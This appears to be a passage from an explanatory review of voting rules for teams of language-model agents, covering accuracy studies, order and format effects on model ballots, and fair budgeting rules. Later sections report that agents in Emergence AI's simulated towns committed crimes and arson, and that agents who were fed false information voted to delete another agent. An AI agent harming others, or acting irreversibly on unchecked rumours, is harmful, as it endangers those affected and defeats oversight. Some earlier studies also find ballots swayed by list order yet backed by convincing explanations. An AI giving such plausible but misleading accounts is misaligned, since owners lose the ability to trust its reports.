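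Cho and colleagues also had three agents, each seeing a different part of the data, predict how a person would rate a film from one to five. After ten rounds, the average error ranged from 0.76 when agents voted by dividing points to 0.88 under unanimity. With only 100 predictions and no error margins, this is weak evidence for any of the rules.

Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons with the leading models of 2026, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. Stronger models may also treat a rule differently. Kang and Yairi, in *The Impact of Protocol Mechanics and Model Capacity on Emergent Behavior*, found that small models rushed into poor agreements, while large ones did not use majority rule to push a minority aside. They attribute this restraint to the models' training. If they are right, a majority rule that looks safe in tests may be less safe with models trained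 differently.

### Replacing or improving the count

Experiments from 2026 more often test alternatives to a simple count. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a language model acting as judge ranked eight candidate answers to each question. Combining its ranking with the number of times each answer appeared was about 71% accurate, well above majority voting on the same answers. The improvement came from questions where the right answer was in the minority. When six or seven of the eight candidates were right, relying on the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. A team could therefore use a judge only when the vote is close, although this would not correct errors made by a large majority.

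*DarkForest* (2026) compared ways of combining the same agents' answers:

| Method | MMLU-Pro | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 53.0% | 65.0% |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 56.4% | 66.6% |
| The full system, which adds a coordinator | 58.4% | 68.0% |

Weighting the votes needed no extra output from the agents and accounts for about half or more of the full system's improvement. These gains are larger than most of the differences between ranking rules in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different agents.

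### How models fill in their ballots

Small changes in presentation can alter a language model's ballot, and the result of any voting rule depends on the ballots cast. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in which models stood in for human voters. These experiments measure whether a model votes as a particular person would, which matters little for a team of robots, and whether it votes the same way when only the presentation changes, which matters for any group that uses models as voters.

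In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues used data from 180 students who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on projects in Zurich. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B to vote 180 times each on the same 24 projects. They compared group rankings using Kendall's *τ*, the share of project pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

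Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that only 40% of the pairs of projects stayed in the same order (*τ* = −0.2). GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but it changed noticeably when the projects kept their places and only their identification numbers were reversed. Neither model simply preferred the projects at the top. Each ballot came with a convincing explanation, so an owner who read the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

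The ballot format also had an effect. Yang and colleagues compared four formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points. Across these formats, the average *τ* was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 often handed out more than ten points. With unlimited approvals, the students approved between 2 and 24 projects, while GPT-4 typically approved about five. The agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' teams approved almost everything, so it is hard to predict how a model will interpret approval.

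Giving each agent a *persona*, a short description of one student's interests, made GPT-4's collective ranking more like the students', raising *τ* from 0.39 to 0.54. GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects without personas, but with them it voted for its assigned district and interests more consistently than the students had. If an owner describes a robot as "responsible for fast deliveries", the robot might likewise give speed more weight than the owner intended.

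The wording of the voting instructions may also affect a ballot, but this effect is hard to isolate. In the benchmark of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, for example, the instruction to act as a voting expert also includes the goal of finding the ballot that gets the model the best achievable winner. A change in the model's vote would not show whether the role or the goal was responsible.

Owners can easily check for presentation effects by giving an agent the same options in several random orders, with new labels each time, and seeing whether its ballot changes. If it does, averaging the ballots removes much of the effect of any one order.

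### Can a voting rule absorb the inconsistency?

In *Generative AI voting* (2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras had six models vote in place of real people in American presidential elections and in a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a description of each voter and had to produce that voter's ballot. On a measure based on pairwise comparisons, their ballots matched the real ones 84.5% of the time in the American elections, which offered two choices, but only 5.7% of the time in the Aarau vote.

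The models were also less consistent than people across ballot formats. People's choices matched 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for the four models with published figures. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent of these models, partly because it kept choosing from the same few projects.

The overall results in Aarau were more accurate than the individual ballots, especially under two rules meant to give each group of voters its fair share. One of them, *equal shares*, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The usual method, called greedy, funds the project with the most votes, then the next, for as long as the money lasts.

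Suppose nine robots have 90 minutes of charging time for joint jobs, and each votes for one job. Job A needs 80 minutes and gets five votes. Job B needs 30 minutes and gets four.

| Votes for A and B | Greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | A | B |
| 4 and 5 | B | B |
| 6 and 3 | A | B |

Under equal shares, each robot controls ten minutes. Job B's supporters together control enough minutes for it in all three cases, and job A's supporters never control enough for theirs, so one mistaken ballot in either direction doesn't change the outcome. Under the greedy rule, a single changed ballot can replace job A with job B.

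The two fair rules' results matched the human outcome 69.9% of the time on average, an advantage of 31.6% over the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes matches more likely, but an advantage of 22.8% remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

Majumdar and colleagues give much the same explanation for this stability as the one in the example. Cheap projects need little support, so they usually win even if many ballots change. That makes the rule resistant to errors, but also less responsive to real changes in what the voters want. The result also applies only when a group can fund several projects at once, so it doesn't cover robots that must choose one speed or one meeting point.

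### Simulated societies that vote on their own rules

The company Emergence AI built simulated towns in which agents vote on their own laws and members. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of models. According to the podcast *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026), a proposal needed 70% approval, and passing it changed the town irreversibly, for instance by deleting an agent. If all ten agents voted, any four of them could block a change.

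The broadcaster NDTV reports that the simulation recorded no crimes in Claude's town and 183 in Grok's, where all the agents died within four days. With only one town per model, nobody can tell how much of this difference was due to chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about voting, because the experiment varied the models and kept the town's rules the same. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* lists the effect of governance mechanisms on long-term stability among the questions the platform could help answer. Answering that question would require several towns that use the same model but different voting rules.

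Other accounts of the towns are anecdotes. The newsletter writer aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, describes an agent called Mira in Gemini's town that took part in arson and later voted for its own deletion "in an act of remorse". Logs could show that Mira cast this vote, but the remorse is an interpretation. NDTV reports that Gemini's town kept all ten of its agents, so either the deletion never happened or the story is about another town.

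In September 2026, Emergence published a second experiment, in which seven towns ran for 16 days. According to *AI智能體投票「殺死」同類* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, the company exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The report does not include how many agents voted or how often such votes occurred, so it shows only that such a vote is possible.

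A high threshold offers little protection against this kind of failure, because a rumour that reaches every voter can produce a large majority. A delay before an irreversible decision takes effect would help more, if an agent or person uses the time to check the rumour.
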